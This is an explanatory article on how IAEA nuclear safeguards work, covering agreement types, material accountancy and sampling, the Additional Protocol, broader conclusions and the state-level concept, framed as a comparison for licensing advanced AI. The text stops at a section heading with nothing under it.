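# The IAEA state-level concept: how nuclear inspections are tailored to each country, and what that implies for AI licensing

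## Nuclear safeguards and the uniform facility criteria

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and record checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, uses to verify that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA's founding statute took effect in 1957, and its inspectors made their first field inspection in 1962. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states and used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

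The IAEA has many places to inspect and a limited staff, so it has to decide how much attention each place gets. From the late 1980s, it generally aimed to give identical reactors the same inspections in every country. Its uniform rules, the Safeguards Criteria, set inspection activities by type of facility and type of material. The IAEA has since moved towards planning for each country as a whole, under what it calls the state-level concept, so a reactor in one country may be inspected more often than an identical one in another. Russia and several other states have seen this as an opening for political discrimination. Governments that want to license advanced AI face a similar choice between applying one standard to every facility of a given kind and treating facilities differently by country.

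### Who inspects, and under what obligation

The IAEA's professional staff, the Secretariat, plans and carries out inspections under a Director General. The Secretariat answers to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states that meets quarterly, according to The Korea Times (2026). The Board approves each safeguards agreement, authorizes the Director General to conclude and implement it, and receives a yearly account of the results, the Safeguards Implementation Report. All member states meet once a year in the General Conference, which passes resolutions and can request explanations but does not direct inspections. International civil servants therefore decide day to day how hard to inspect a given country, and they answer to a board of governments that have inspected facilities of their own. Much of the later argument concerns how far those governments trust the staff to use this discretion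 evenly.

Most IAEA inspections stem from Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. According to the IAEA safeguards glossary (2022), the treaty limits these inspections to verifying that the state is keeping its promise. The treaty does not set an inspection schedule. Each state negotiates a separate agreement with the IAEA that determines what inspectors may look at.

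### Three types of safeguards agreement

Each non-nuclear-weapon state that is party to the NPT concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on a model that the Board approved in 1971. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including material that the state should have declared but did not. Three states outside the treaty, India, Israel and Pakistan, have item-specific agreements, which are based on an older model from 1965 and cover only listed facilities, material or equipment. Many of these agreements began because a supplier would sell a reactor only if the IAEA applied safeguards to it.

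The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each has nonetheless signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists some or all of its civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. From about the start of the safeguards system, other countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American, Soviet or British competitors escaped them. The voluntary offers were meant partly to ease this commercial concern.

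| Agreement | States | Scope | What the IAEA tries to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared sites; undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |
| Item-specific agreement | India, Israel, Pakistan | Listed facilities, material or equipment | Diversion of the listed material; misuse of the listed items |
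| Voluntary offer agreement | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Material in facilities that the state offers and the IAEA selects | Withdrawal of material from safeguards, except as the agreement allows |

Because of these differences, identical reactors in different countries may not all be subject to inspection. If one manufacturer builds the same reactor in Canada, India and the United States, inspectors cover the Canadian one automatically. They cover the Indian one only if it is on India's list, and the American one only if the United States offers it and the IAEA selects it. The IAEA pledges consistency and non-discrimination only among states "with the same type of safeguards agreement", according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The remaining question is whether the IAEA treats identical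 reactors alike when they are in two countries that both have comprehensive agreements.

Most states with safeguards agreements have comprehensive ones. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Five of these states had voluntary offer agreements and three had item-specific agreements, leaving 183 with comprehensive agreements. Of the 191, 144 had also brought into force an Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Three non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT still had no agreement in force. Comprehensive agreements for Guinea and Somalia entered into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). In July 2026,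 Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, gave 192 as the number of states where the IAEA implements safeguards, which is a slightly different count because an agreement can be in force in a country where no inspections take place.

Few of the 183 states have much to inspect. States with very little nuclear material and no nuclear facility may add a small quantities protocol to their comprehensive agreement. The protocol suspends most of the agreement's detailed procedures, and the original 1974 text suspends nearly all of them. Under that text, a state sends no initial report of its material, and inspectors have no right of access for inspections. The state also does not have to provide design information on a new facility until it is about to bring nuclear material in, so it could build most of a reactor without telling the IAEA. In September 2005 the Board recognised this as a weakness in the safeguards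 system and approved a revised text. A state that accepts the revised text must report its material and admit inspectors, and it loses the protocol once it decides to build a facility.

By mid-2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original one. The IAEA no longer draws a yearly conclusion for those 13 because it has too little to base one on. Together, the two groups make up 99 of the 183 states, so arguments about how often inspectors should come and how much they should check mainly concern the other 84. Saudi Arabia joined those 84 in the year to June 2025 by giving up its original protocol, which brought it under the full procedures.

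### Counting nuclear material

Inspectors in those 84 states spend much of their time on material accountancy, which works like warehouse bookkeeping. A plant's operator records how much material was there at the start of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. Staff then take a physical inventory and compare it with the calculated amount. If a plant began the year with 200 kg of plutonium, received 60 kg and shipped 50 kg, it should have 210 kg. If the inventory finds 209.4 kg, the 0.6 kg difference is called "material unaccounted for".

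Some imbalance of this kind is normal wherever people handle nuclear material as powder, gas or liquid, because scales have errors and material clings to the inside of pipes. Accounting is easier at a power reactor, where fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. IAEA inspectors measure some items themselves and compare each result with the operator's figure, looking both for a large discrepancy in one item and for a series of small ones in the same direction. They also judge whether the overall imbalance is larger than measurement error would explain. A stricter threshold catches more real losses but produces more false accusations, so the IAEA has to choose acceptable rates of both misses and false alarms. Cameras and seals let inspectors rely on findings from earlier visits. If a container's seal is intact, they need not measure its contents again.

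Nuclear material accountancy needs standards for how large a loss matters and how quickly and reliably inspectors should detect it. The 1971 model agreement stated the goal only in words, as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", a phrase quoted in the treaty verification tutorial by NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security. The negotiators left the numbers to an advisory group of technical experts. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research organisation, the group worked for several years and submitted its estimates in 1977. It translated the goal into an amount of material, a detection time, a detection probability and a false alarm probability, which inspectors could use to plan their work.

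The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of a state building a bomb cannot be excluded. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA (2025) defines as uranium containing 20 per cent or more uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. That amount is contained in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 125 kg enriched to 20 per cent. The same figures apply to every country, regardless of its engineers' skill.

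The IAEA sets how often inspectors return according to its timeliness goals for detecting diversion. These goals are based on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the core of a weapon. The goal is one month for unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium; three months for irradiated direct-use material, such as the plutonium in spent reactor fuel; and one year for indirect-use material, such as natural or low-enriched uranium, which a state would first have to enrich or irradiate.

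When the Secretariat set these intervals, it assumed that it could not rule out any state's technical capability to process diverted material. This assumption is important to the argument about fairness. The same three-month interval applies to spent fuel in a country with a large reprocessing industry, which routinely extracts plutonium, and in a country that has never built even a laboratory for the purpose.

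The goals are planning targets, and inspectors can be prevented from meeting them. The goal for unirradiated highly enriched uranium is a monthly check, but The Korea Times reported in June 2026 that the IAEA had still not returned to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed a year earlier. The European Union noted that month that the IAEA had drawn no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

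### How many items an inspector checks

The last planning number is the detection probability, the chance that an inspection will reveal a diversion of one significant quantity if it has happened. The IAEA's Safeguards Criteria use three levels: low (20 per cent), medium (50 per cent) and high (90 per cent). The level depends on the type of material and the purpose of the visit, such as a yearly stocktaking or an interim check for sudden diversion. The Secretariat set higher levels for material that could be used more directly in a weapon.

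A detection probability becomes a workload through a sampling formula. Suppose a store holds N similar items, and a diverter would have to empty D of them to collect one significant quantity. An inspector picks n items at random and measures them. Any one emptied item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all D of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N) to the power D. Call the accepted chance of missing the diversion b. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

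n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, four cans make up a significant quantity of 8 kg, so D is 4. For 90 per cent detection, b is 0.1 and its fourth root is about 0.56, so the inspector must check about 44 cans.

| Detection probability | Accepted chance of a miss (b) | Cans to check out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 44 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 6 |

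The IAEA uses "intensity" to mean how much inspectors do once they are inside a facility. Going from a low to a high detection probability multiplies the work by about seven, in the same room and with the same plutonium. Frequency is the number of inspections in a year.

The formula is an approximation because inspectors do not put a can back after checking it, so they cannot draw it twice. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr of the IAEA found that the exact method never needs more samples than the formula in cases relevant to safeguards, and needs at most three fewer. In the example above, both methods give the same three answers. The true chance of a miss is 9.4 per cent with 44 cans checked and just over 10 per cent with 43.

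The sampling plans also assume that all items hold the same mass and that a diverter empties as few of them as possible. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* replaces the first assumption with a model in which the mass varies from item to item, so the number of items a diverter needs also varies. If a few of the cans in the example held 4 kg and the diverter knew which ones, emptying two would be enough, and a sample of 44 would detect the theft with a probability of about 69 per cent instead of the planned 90 per cent.

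A diverter might also take a little plutonium from many cans. Removing a tenth from each means tampering with 40 cans, and by the same formula an inspector who checks only six has a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. But the instrument must be precise enough to detect that a can is missing a tenth of its plutonium, and precise measurements are slow and expensive. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many items with careful ones on a few.

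Frequency and intensity also interact. If inspectors visited the plutonium store every month, they would check 528 cans a year at the high setting and 72 at the low setting. Even at the low setting, where each visit has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the diversion, twelve visits give a 93 per cent chance of finding it at some point in the year, as long as the emptied cans stay in place and each visit draws a fresh sample. But the discovery may not come until the tenth month, and the one-month goal exists because a state might need no longer than that to make a weapon from the plutonium. An inspectorate that cuts intensity and keeps frequency therefore accepts later detection. That may still be enough to deter a state from cheating, but it gives less assurance than the timeliness goal calls for.

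### What the uniform criteria did well and badly

The Safeguards Criteria tied these numbers to particular types of facility. To write them, the Secretariat examined how material could leave each type of nuclear facility, or how an operator could secretly produce more. It then estimated how long converting the material to weapons use would take and listed the activities inspectors should carry out there. From the late 1980s, the criteria gave instructions for each facility type, with the frequency and intensity of inspections adjusted for the quantity and type of material on site.

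One merit of such a system is predictability. An operator knows roughly how many inspections its type of plant will receive and can schedule stocktaking and shutdowns around them. A finance ministry can budget for escorts and records. The IAEA can measure its own performance by counting how many of the listed activities its inspectors completed.

Uniform criteria also let a government that suspects unfair treatment compare its inspection load with a common rule. If its neighbour receives fewer visits, the reason is something both governments can count, such as kilograms of plutonium or the number of reactors, so IAEA officials don't have to judge either country. The criteria also assume that any state might have the skill to process diverted material. This assumption treats all states equally, and it protects against the possibility that a state has a secret reprocessing plant that inspectors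 don't know about.

In practice, inspections were never completely uniform. New techniques, for example, spread unevenly. According to the IAEA's 2014 account, by the end of 2013 it was running 278 remote monitoring systems, which send camera and radiation data to Vienna, in 22 states. It also had short-notice inspection schemes at 46 facilities in 13 states. A plant could have such an arrangement only if its operator or government could meet certain practical conditions. From 2001 the IAEA also began to adjust the Criteria, often by relaxing them, for states with an Additional Protocol and a finding that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. So two similar plants could have rather different inspection routines well before anyone proposed tailoring safeguards to every state.

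The best-documented fault of the Criteria is that they left out the purpose of each inspection activity. The Secretariat had designed each activity to detect a particular form of diversion, but it wrote down only the activities, and inspectors lost track of the reasons for them. In 2014 the IAEA concluded that its staff had focused more on completing the specified activities than on meeting the objectives behind them, and it described this practice as working "mechanistically". The Secretariat was arguing for its own reform at the time, so it had an interest in criticizing the old method, but it was also admitting a fault in its own work. Its explanation is plausible, because when managers score inspectors on completed tasks, a visit that adds nothing to what a camera has already recorded counts as much as one that closes a real gap, and inspectors concentrate on completing tasks.

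Another fault of counting by facility is that it concentrates inspections in countries with large nuclear industries. If each reactor of a certain type requires a set number of inspections, a country with twenty of them receives about twenty times the attention of a country with one. This is partly justified, because more material offers more opportunities to take a significant quantity. But a would-be proliferator needs only the first few significant quantities, and the twentieth well-run reactor in an open country adds little to the danger. A state with one small declared reactor and a hidden plant elsewhere would receive very little attention, because the Criteria dealt with declared facilities. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War made that gap impossible to ignore.

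Budget pressure made both complaints more pressing. In the five years to 2014, the IAEA took on 14 per cent more nuclear material and 136 additional facilities and other locations, without a matching increase in its resources. Under a fixed rule, that growth directly increases the number of inspector-days required. The Secretariat could ask member states for a larger budget, let some of the listed activities lapse, or look for places where fewer inspections would be enough.

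Uniform rules also depend less on how well the IAEA knows a country. They waste effort on states that lack the means to misuse their material, but an error about a state's capability does not change the inspections at its declared plants. Tailored rules save that effort when the IAEA judges capability correctly, but an error can lead to too little inspection where the danger lies. The choice depends partly on how well an international body can learn what a country is able to build, and partly on whether other countries will accept its estimate.

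### The state-level concept

The IAEA's alternative is the state-level concept, a term the Secretariat has used since 2004. Under this concept, the IAEA considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole when it plans, carries out and evaluates safeguards, within the limits of the state's safeguards agreement. For each state, the Secretariat sets objectives, chooses inspection measures to meet them, and records both in an internal document called the state-level approach. It takes certain characteristics of the state into account, evaluates all the relevant information it holds, and draws a conclusion about the state every year. The concept gives the IAEA no new legal rights, and accountancy remains central, but the frequency and intensity of permitted measures may vary between countries. In a store of a hundred plutonium cans, for example, inspectors might check 16 in one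 country and 44 in another.

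## The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

To plan inspections for a country as a whole, the IAEA has to know what nuclear work goes on there, including work the government has not declared. Comprehensive safeguards agreements covered undeclared material, but until the 1990s inspectors spent their time checking each state's own declaration. They could confirm that the declaration was correct but had few means of confirming that it was complete.

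### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. In the 1980s inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year, checked the fuel of its research reactors and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and its teams uncovered a weapons programme that employed several thousand people. Iraq had built electromagnetic separators, which enrich uranium by bending beams of uranium ions in a magnetic field, and had worked on gas centrifuges and bomb design. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the reactors, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

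Checks on declared material still mattered. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. It planned to do so between two inspections, but the war interrupted the work. Iraq's case exposed a weakness in the timing of inspections as well as the much larger gap in where inspectors could look.

The problem in North Korea's case was a false declaration. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and in May it gave the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material. The country declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing building at Yongbyon and sent the samples for analysis. Reprocessing removes americium, but one isotope of plutonium then decays into americium-241 with a half-life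 of about 14 years, so analysts can date the separation from the ratio of the two. The samples indicated at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two concealed waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit them as a special inspection, which it can request when ordinary inspections and the state's own information are not enough. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council in April. The IAEA had a formal right to look beyond declared sites, but it could use that right only by openly accusing a government, and it had relied on American satellites to know where to look.

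### Programme 93+2

The Secretariat began a review of safeguards in December 1993. It called the review Programme 93+2 because it meant to finish within two years, in time for the 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT. Staff sorted the possible reforms by legal authority.

Some reforms needed no new agreement with states. For example, inspectors could take environmental samples in places they already had a right to enter, and analysts could make more use of published information. In 1992 the Board had asked governments to report a new facility when they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. The Secretariat went ahead with these measures from 1995. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) lists early design information, environmental sampling and satellite imagery among the strengthening measures it uses under a comprehensive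 agreement alone.

Other reforms required consent because they would oblige governments to describe places that held no nuclear material and to open those places to inspectors. A committee of the Board negotiated these reforms, and in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, the standard text on which each state's own protocol is based. These measures still apply only where a government has accepted a protocol, while those that the Secretariat placed under existing authority apply in every state with a comprehensive agreement.

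### What the Protocol adds

Under a comprehensive agreement alone, a state reports its nuclear material and the design and operation of its facilities. With an Additional Protocol, it must also describe:

- fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material;
- every building on a nuclear site, including canteens and offices;
- factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge rotors;
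- uranium mines and ore-processing plants;
- exports of specialised equipment and material;
- its plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The first declaration is due within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, and the state updates most of it every year. Analysts use the declarations to check whether the parts of a country's nuclear industry are consistent with each other. If a factory reports making rotors for 1,000 centrifuges and the country's only enrichment plant has 400, the other 600 need an explanation. Without the Protocol, the IAEA might never learn of the factory. Iraq's separators had needed large magnets and vacuum equipment years before they needed much uranium, so an inspectorate that tracked only uranium was bound to detect the program late.

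Inspectors can follow up such questions through complementary access, visits to locations beyond the ordinary inspection points. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. In two hours, an operator could shred documents or lock a cupboard, but would have trouble removing a row of centrifuges and cleaning the room well enough that laboratory tests would find no trace of them.

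The Protocol limits these visits and bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may visit nuclear sites and mines selectively to confirm that nothing undeclared is there, but at an equipment factory they need a question or inconsistency to resolve, and the government normally gets a chance to explain first. The IAEA must give its reasons in writing. The government may also arrange managed access, for instance by covering equipment to protect commercial secrets or designs that would help a proliferator, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The IAEA may also ask to take environmental samples at a specific place outside the declared locations. If the government cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request by other means, such as sampling at an adjacent location.

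Environmental sampling works because nuclear processing sheds particles that are very hard to clean up. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual uranium particles from the cloth, each perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre across. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium only to 5 per cent and the cloth has particles enriched to 20 per cent, either the plant has made something it did not declare or the particles came from elsewhere, perhaps on second-hand equipment. Inspectors have to use other means to find out which. Xinhua reports that in 2025 the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

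The IAEA used this combination in Iran, which applied the Protocol provisionally from 2016 until February 2021. Inspectors used complementary access to visit three locations that Iran had not declared, and Iran later had to explain uranium particles produced by human activity at one of them. In 2023, after Iran supplied information, the IAEA stopped treating the particles as an outstanding matter but kept its assessment that undeclared nuclear work had taken place there.

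| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material; design and operation of facilities | Also research without nuclear material, all buildings on nuclear sites, mines, equipment manufacture and exports, ten-year plans |
| Access at nuclear sites | Agreed points for routine inspection; visits to verify design | Also any building on the site, with two hours' notice during an inspection |
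| Access elsewhere | Special inspection, which in practice needs the state's cooperation | Complementary access, normally with 24 hours' notice |
| Environmental samples | Where inspectors already have access | Also during complementary access and at places the IAEA names |
| Satellite images and published information | Yes | Yes |
| Strongest yearly conclusion | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |

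### How a state gains and loses the broader conclusion

The broader conclusion is the strongest finding in the table, and the IAEA considers it only for states that have both agreements in force. In every state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA checks for signs that anyone has diverted declared material or secretly produced or processed material at declared sites. To draw the broader conclusion, it must find no such signs, finish evaluating the country as a whole, and find no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in it.

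The IAEA describes that evaluation as a test of consistency. Staff compare what the state has declared with what inspectors found and with other information, such as open sources or material from third parties. They check that the state submitted its reports and gave the required access, and they follow up every anomaly. The Secretariat can draw the conclusion once this work is complete and it judges that no finding raises a safeguards concern. There is no fixed deadline, and staff have to decide when they have enough information.

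Reaching the broader conclusion can take a long time. Japan's Protocol took effect in December 1999, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for the country's activities in 2003. The United Arab Emirates brought its Protocol into force in 2010, but Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the conclusion for 2025 was its fourth in a row, so the first was for 2022. Morocco, whose Protocol dates from 2011, received its first for 2024, according to the IAEA. Iraq also has a Protocol, and it was among the 62 states still under evaluation at the end of 2023.

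The list of countries with the broader conclusion does not closely follow political alliances. For 2023 the IAEA drew the conclusion for Cuba, Nicaragua and Viet Nam, as well as for Germany and Japan, while Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica were still waiting for it. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the IAEA uses the finding to reward friends of the West. It cannot rule out bias in harder cases, because few governments care how quickly the Secretariat finishes its work on a country with almost no nuclear industry.

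Even the broader conclusion rests on finding no indications of a hidden programme, so its value depends on how well the IAEA could have detected one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a country has a secret plant. If the IAEA would notice such a plant 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 2 per cent. If it would notice only 20 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers it to about 8 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but the same reasoning explains why the IAEA does not offer the same assurance about a state without the Protocol, even when it has found nothing wrong.

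The Secretariat repeats the evaluation every year. The conclusion depends on what inspectors can establish, so a state can lose it without doing anything wrong if a war keeps them out. Ukraine held the conclusion in earlier years, but in June 2026 the European Union regretted that the IAEA had "again" been unable to draw it, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some material that Ukraine had previously declared. The IAEA found no indications that would raise a proliferation concern, and it still drew the narrower conclusion about declared material.

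The yearly totals also hide some turnover. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Lesotho received its first broader conclusion for 2023, yet the total was 74 for both 2022 and 2023, so at least one country that had the conclusion for 2022 must have lost it.

### Lighter inspections under integrated safeguards

The broader conclusion allows the IAEA to introduce integrated safeguards, an optimised and often lighter mix of the measures available under the two agreements. Staff must first write a state-level approach and complete practical arrangements. In 2023 the IAEA ran integrated safeguards in 70 of the 74 states with the broader conclusion. The exceptions were Lesotho, Nicaragua, Paraguay and the United Arab Emirates, which is the only one of the four with nuclear power plants.

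At Japan's ordinary light-water power reactors, for example, inspectors came roughly every three months under the Safeguards Criteria, in line with the three-month goal for plutonium in spent fuel. After Japan moved to integrated safeguards in September 2004, they made one scheduled stocktaking visit a year, with random inspections at short notice in between. Twenty such reactors would get 20 scheduled visits a year instead of 80, plus the random ones. Operators cannot predict which plants inspectors will choose, so any plant could be visited at any time, even though most receive fewer visits than before.

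The three-month goal allows for the possibility that a state has a secret reprocessing plant ready to extract the plutonium. If the IAEA has good evidence that no such plant exists, a state that diverted spent fuel would have to build one before it could extract the plutonium, giving inspectors more time to notice the loss. The IAEA therefore lengthened the goal for spent fuel to as much as a year in states with the broader conclusion.

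A mistake is more dangerous under this arrangement. When inspectors come every three months, a hidden reprocessing plant is still a danger, but they should discover the missing fuel fairly soon. If the IAEA wrongly concludes that there is no such plant and reduces its visits, it may miss both the plant and the diversion for most of a year. The random inspections reduce this risk but do not remove it. Integrated safeguards can therefore safely reduce inspection effort only if complementary access and the analysis in Vienna are good enough to justify the longer interval.

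### The yearly conclusions by legal status

The IAEA words its conclusion differently for each type of agreement. The table gives the number of states in each group, based on the IAEA's statement for 2023 and on figures for 2024 from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

| Legal status | Yearly conclusion | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 74 | 75 |
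| | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; wider evaluation continuing | 62 | 61 |
| | None | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 45 | 31 |
| | None | 0 | 14 |
| Item-specific agreement | Listed material, facilities and items remained in peaceful activities | 3 | 3 |
| Voluntary offer agreement | Safeguarded material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 | 5 |
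| NPT party without its required agreement | None | 4 | 3 |

North Korea is missing from the table because the IAEA carries out no safeguards there. For 2025, the number of states with both agreements rose to 138. According to the European Union, 75 of them again had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation. Nearly three decades after the Board approved the Model Protocol, almost half of the states that have accepted it are still waiting for the conclusion or have lost it.

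Most of the change between the two columns comes from small quantities protocols. Fifteen states still had the original 1974 text at the end of 2024, and the IAEA drew no conclusion for any of them. For 2023, it had still reported that declared material in such states remained in peaceful activities. But without an initial report or inspections, finding no sign of diversion meant very little. The IAEA announced in its 2023 statement that it would stop drawing conclusions for these states, citing these limits and the long time governments had been given to adopt the revised text.

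The policy costs the IAEA nothing and gives those governments a reason to amend their small quantities protocols, because a missing conclusion in a public report is mildly embarrassing. According to the IAEA, Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone amended theirs in 2024, and Bolivia gave its up. One of the 15 remaining states had an Additional Protocol in force but still received no conclusion. The wider powers of an Additional Protocol cannot make up for a missing inventory of the state's nuclear material.

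Iran falls outside the normal pattern for a different reason. The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about Iran's previously declared material because it lacked access that Iran already owed under its comprehensive agreement. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution that passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, the IAEA Board said that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons.

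### Whether the Protocol is a standard or a choice

Supporters of the Protocol want governments to treat it as part of normal safeguards. The European Union calls the combination of a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol "the current verification standard under the NPT". The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) made the same case in a statement to the Board in June 2026, and counted 140 states with both agreements after Guinea and Somalia joined that year. It also cited the experience of the early 1990s. Inspectors who can draw conclusions only about declared material cannot tell a state's neighbours whether the state is keeping its promise not to make weapons. The IAEA says that without the Protocol's measures it cannot give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

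Brazil and Argentina have long insisted that accepting the Protocol is voluntary, and legally they are right. Article III of the NPT requires a safeguards agreement but does not mention the Protocol, which negotiators wrote almost thirty years later. The parties to the treaty confirmed at their 2010 review conference that concluding an additional protocol is a sovereign decision, although the protocol binds a state once in force. Three-quarters of states with comprehensive safeguards agreements have accepted the Protocol, which is a good reason to recommend it to the rest but does not oblige them to accept it.

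Brazil also objects on grounds of fairness. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy rejected additions to the NPT that would tighten restrictions on countries like Brazil until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, which the treaty also calls for. Brazil has commercial and military interests at stake too. It enriches uranium with centrifuges of its own design, which it partly screened from inspectors in a dispute in 2004, and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Egypt has linked its refusal of the protocol to Israel's absence from the treaty.

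The two South American countries also point to their joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, set up in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities, alongside the IAEA. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, gave this arrangement some recognition in 2011. Its rules for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology require the buyer to have an Additional Protocol or, until it does, an approved regional accounting arrangement.

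Neighbours who were once rivals have good reason to watch each other closely, so the joint agency provides real reassurance. But its main task is accounting for nuclear material, and it has no equivalent of the Protocol's declarations about equipment factories or its complementary access to them. It therefore repeats and strengthens the kind of check that worked in Iraq, while leaving open the gap that Iraq exposed. The disarmament argument is a serious complaint about the nuclear-weapon states' conduct, but it does not affect how much the IAEA can know about Brazil.

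### Whether the state-level concept brings in the same powers

Governments that have declined the Protocol also worry that if the IAEA tries to find undeclared activities everywhere, it might press for the information and access they refused in 1997. Under the state-level concept, IAEA staff consider every plausible way a state could obtain material for a weapon, including steps at secret plants, even for states without the Protocol. Russia has raised a broader version of this objection.

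The IAEA denies any such effect. In its 2025 report to the General Conference, it wrote that its revised procedure for state-level approaches has "no impact on the existing rights and obligations" of states or the agency and does not change how they are interpreted. Each plan may use only the measures that the state's own agreement provides for. This answers the legal part of the worry. An inspector in Brazil still has no right to visit a rotor factory on 24 hours' notice, and no internal planning document can create one. If the Secretariat believed that something was hidden there, it would have to ask for voluntary access or request a special inspection, as it did in North Korea.

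In practice, the IAEA can get part of the information that the Protocol's declarations would have provided from satellite images, trade data and published research, which it needs no consent to collect. It can also make more use of its existing rights. According to the 2025 report, the level of detection the IAEA seeks depends partly on a state's safeguards agreement and on the conclusion the state has received. A country that declines the Protocol cannot receive the broader conclusion or the lighter inspections that come with it, so it faces heavier inspections at its declared plants. This was already true under integrated safeguards, before the Secretariat extended state-level planning to other countries.

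The IAEA has a reasonable case for inspecting declared material more often in states without the Additional Protocol. It knows less about those states, and frequent checks partly compensate for the risk that a hidden plant could process the material. The extra inspections make sense as protection against diversion, but they would be hard to defend as a substitute for complementary access, because checks at a declared reactor cannot reveal a hidden enrichment plant elsewhere in the country.

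The assurances in the 2025 report have limited bearing on Brazil or Argentina, because the revised procedure was written for states that already have the Protocol and the broader conclusion. By June 2025 the IAEA had prepared or updated plans for 45 of those states. It was still adapting the procedure for states with only a comprehensive agreement, where staff will have to set targets for detecting secret activities without the access the Protocol would give.

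## From acquisition paths to a yearly inspection plan

The Secretariat decides how many inspections a country should receive by working backwards from the material a bomb would need. Its staff list the ways the country could obtain that material, decide what chance they want of detecting each one, and choose inspections and desk research to achieve it. They record the result in the country's state-level approach and carry it out through a yearly plan.

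A state evaluation group does most of this work, and the IAEA has one for every state with a safeguards agreement in force. A country officer leads the group, and its members are Department of Safeguards staff who know the kind of nuclear industry the country has. Others join when needed, according to *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (2014), an IAEA symposium paper. The same group evaluates this year's inspection results and plans next year's inspections. This keeps knowledge of the country in one place, but a mistaken belief about the country can affect both the evaluation and the plan.

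### One path to plutonium

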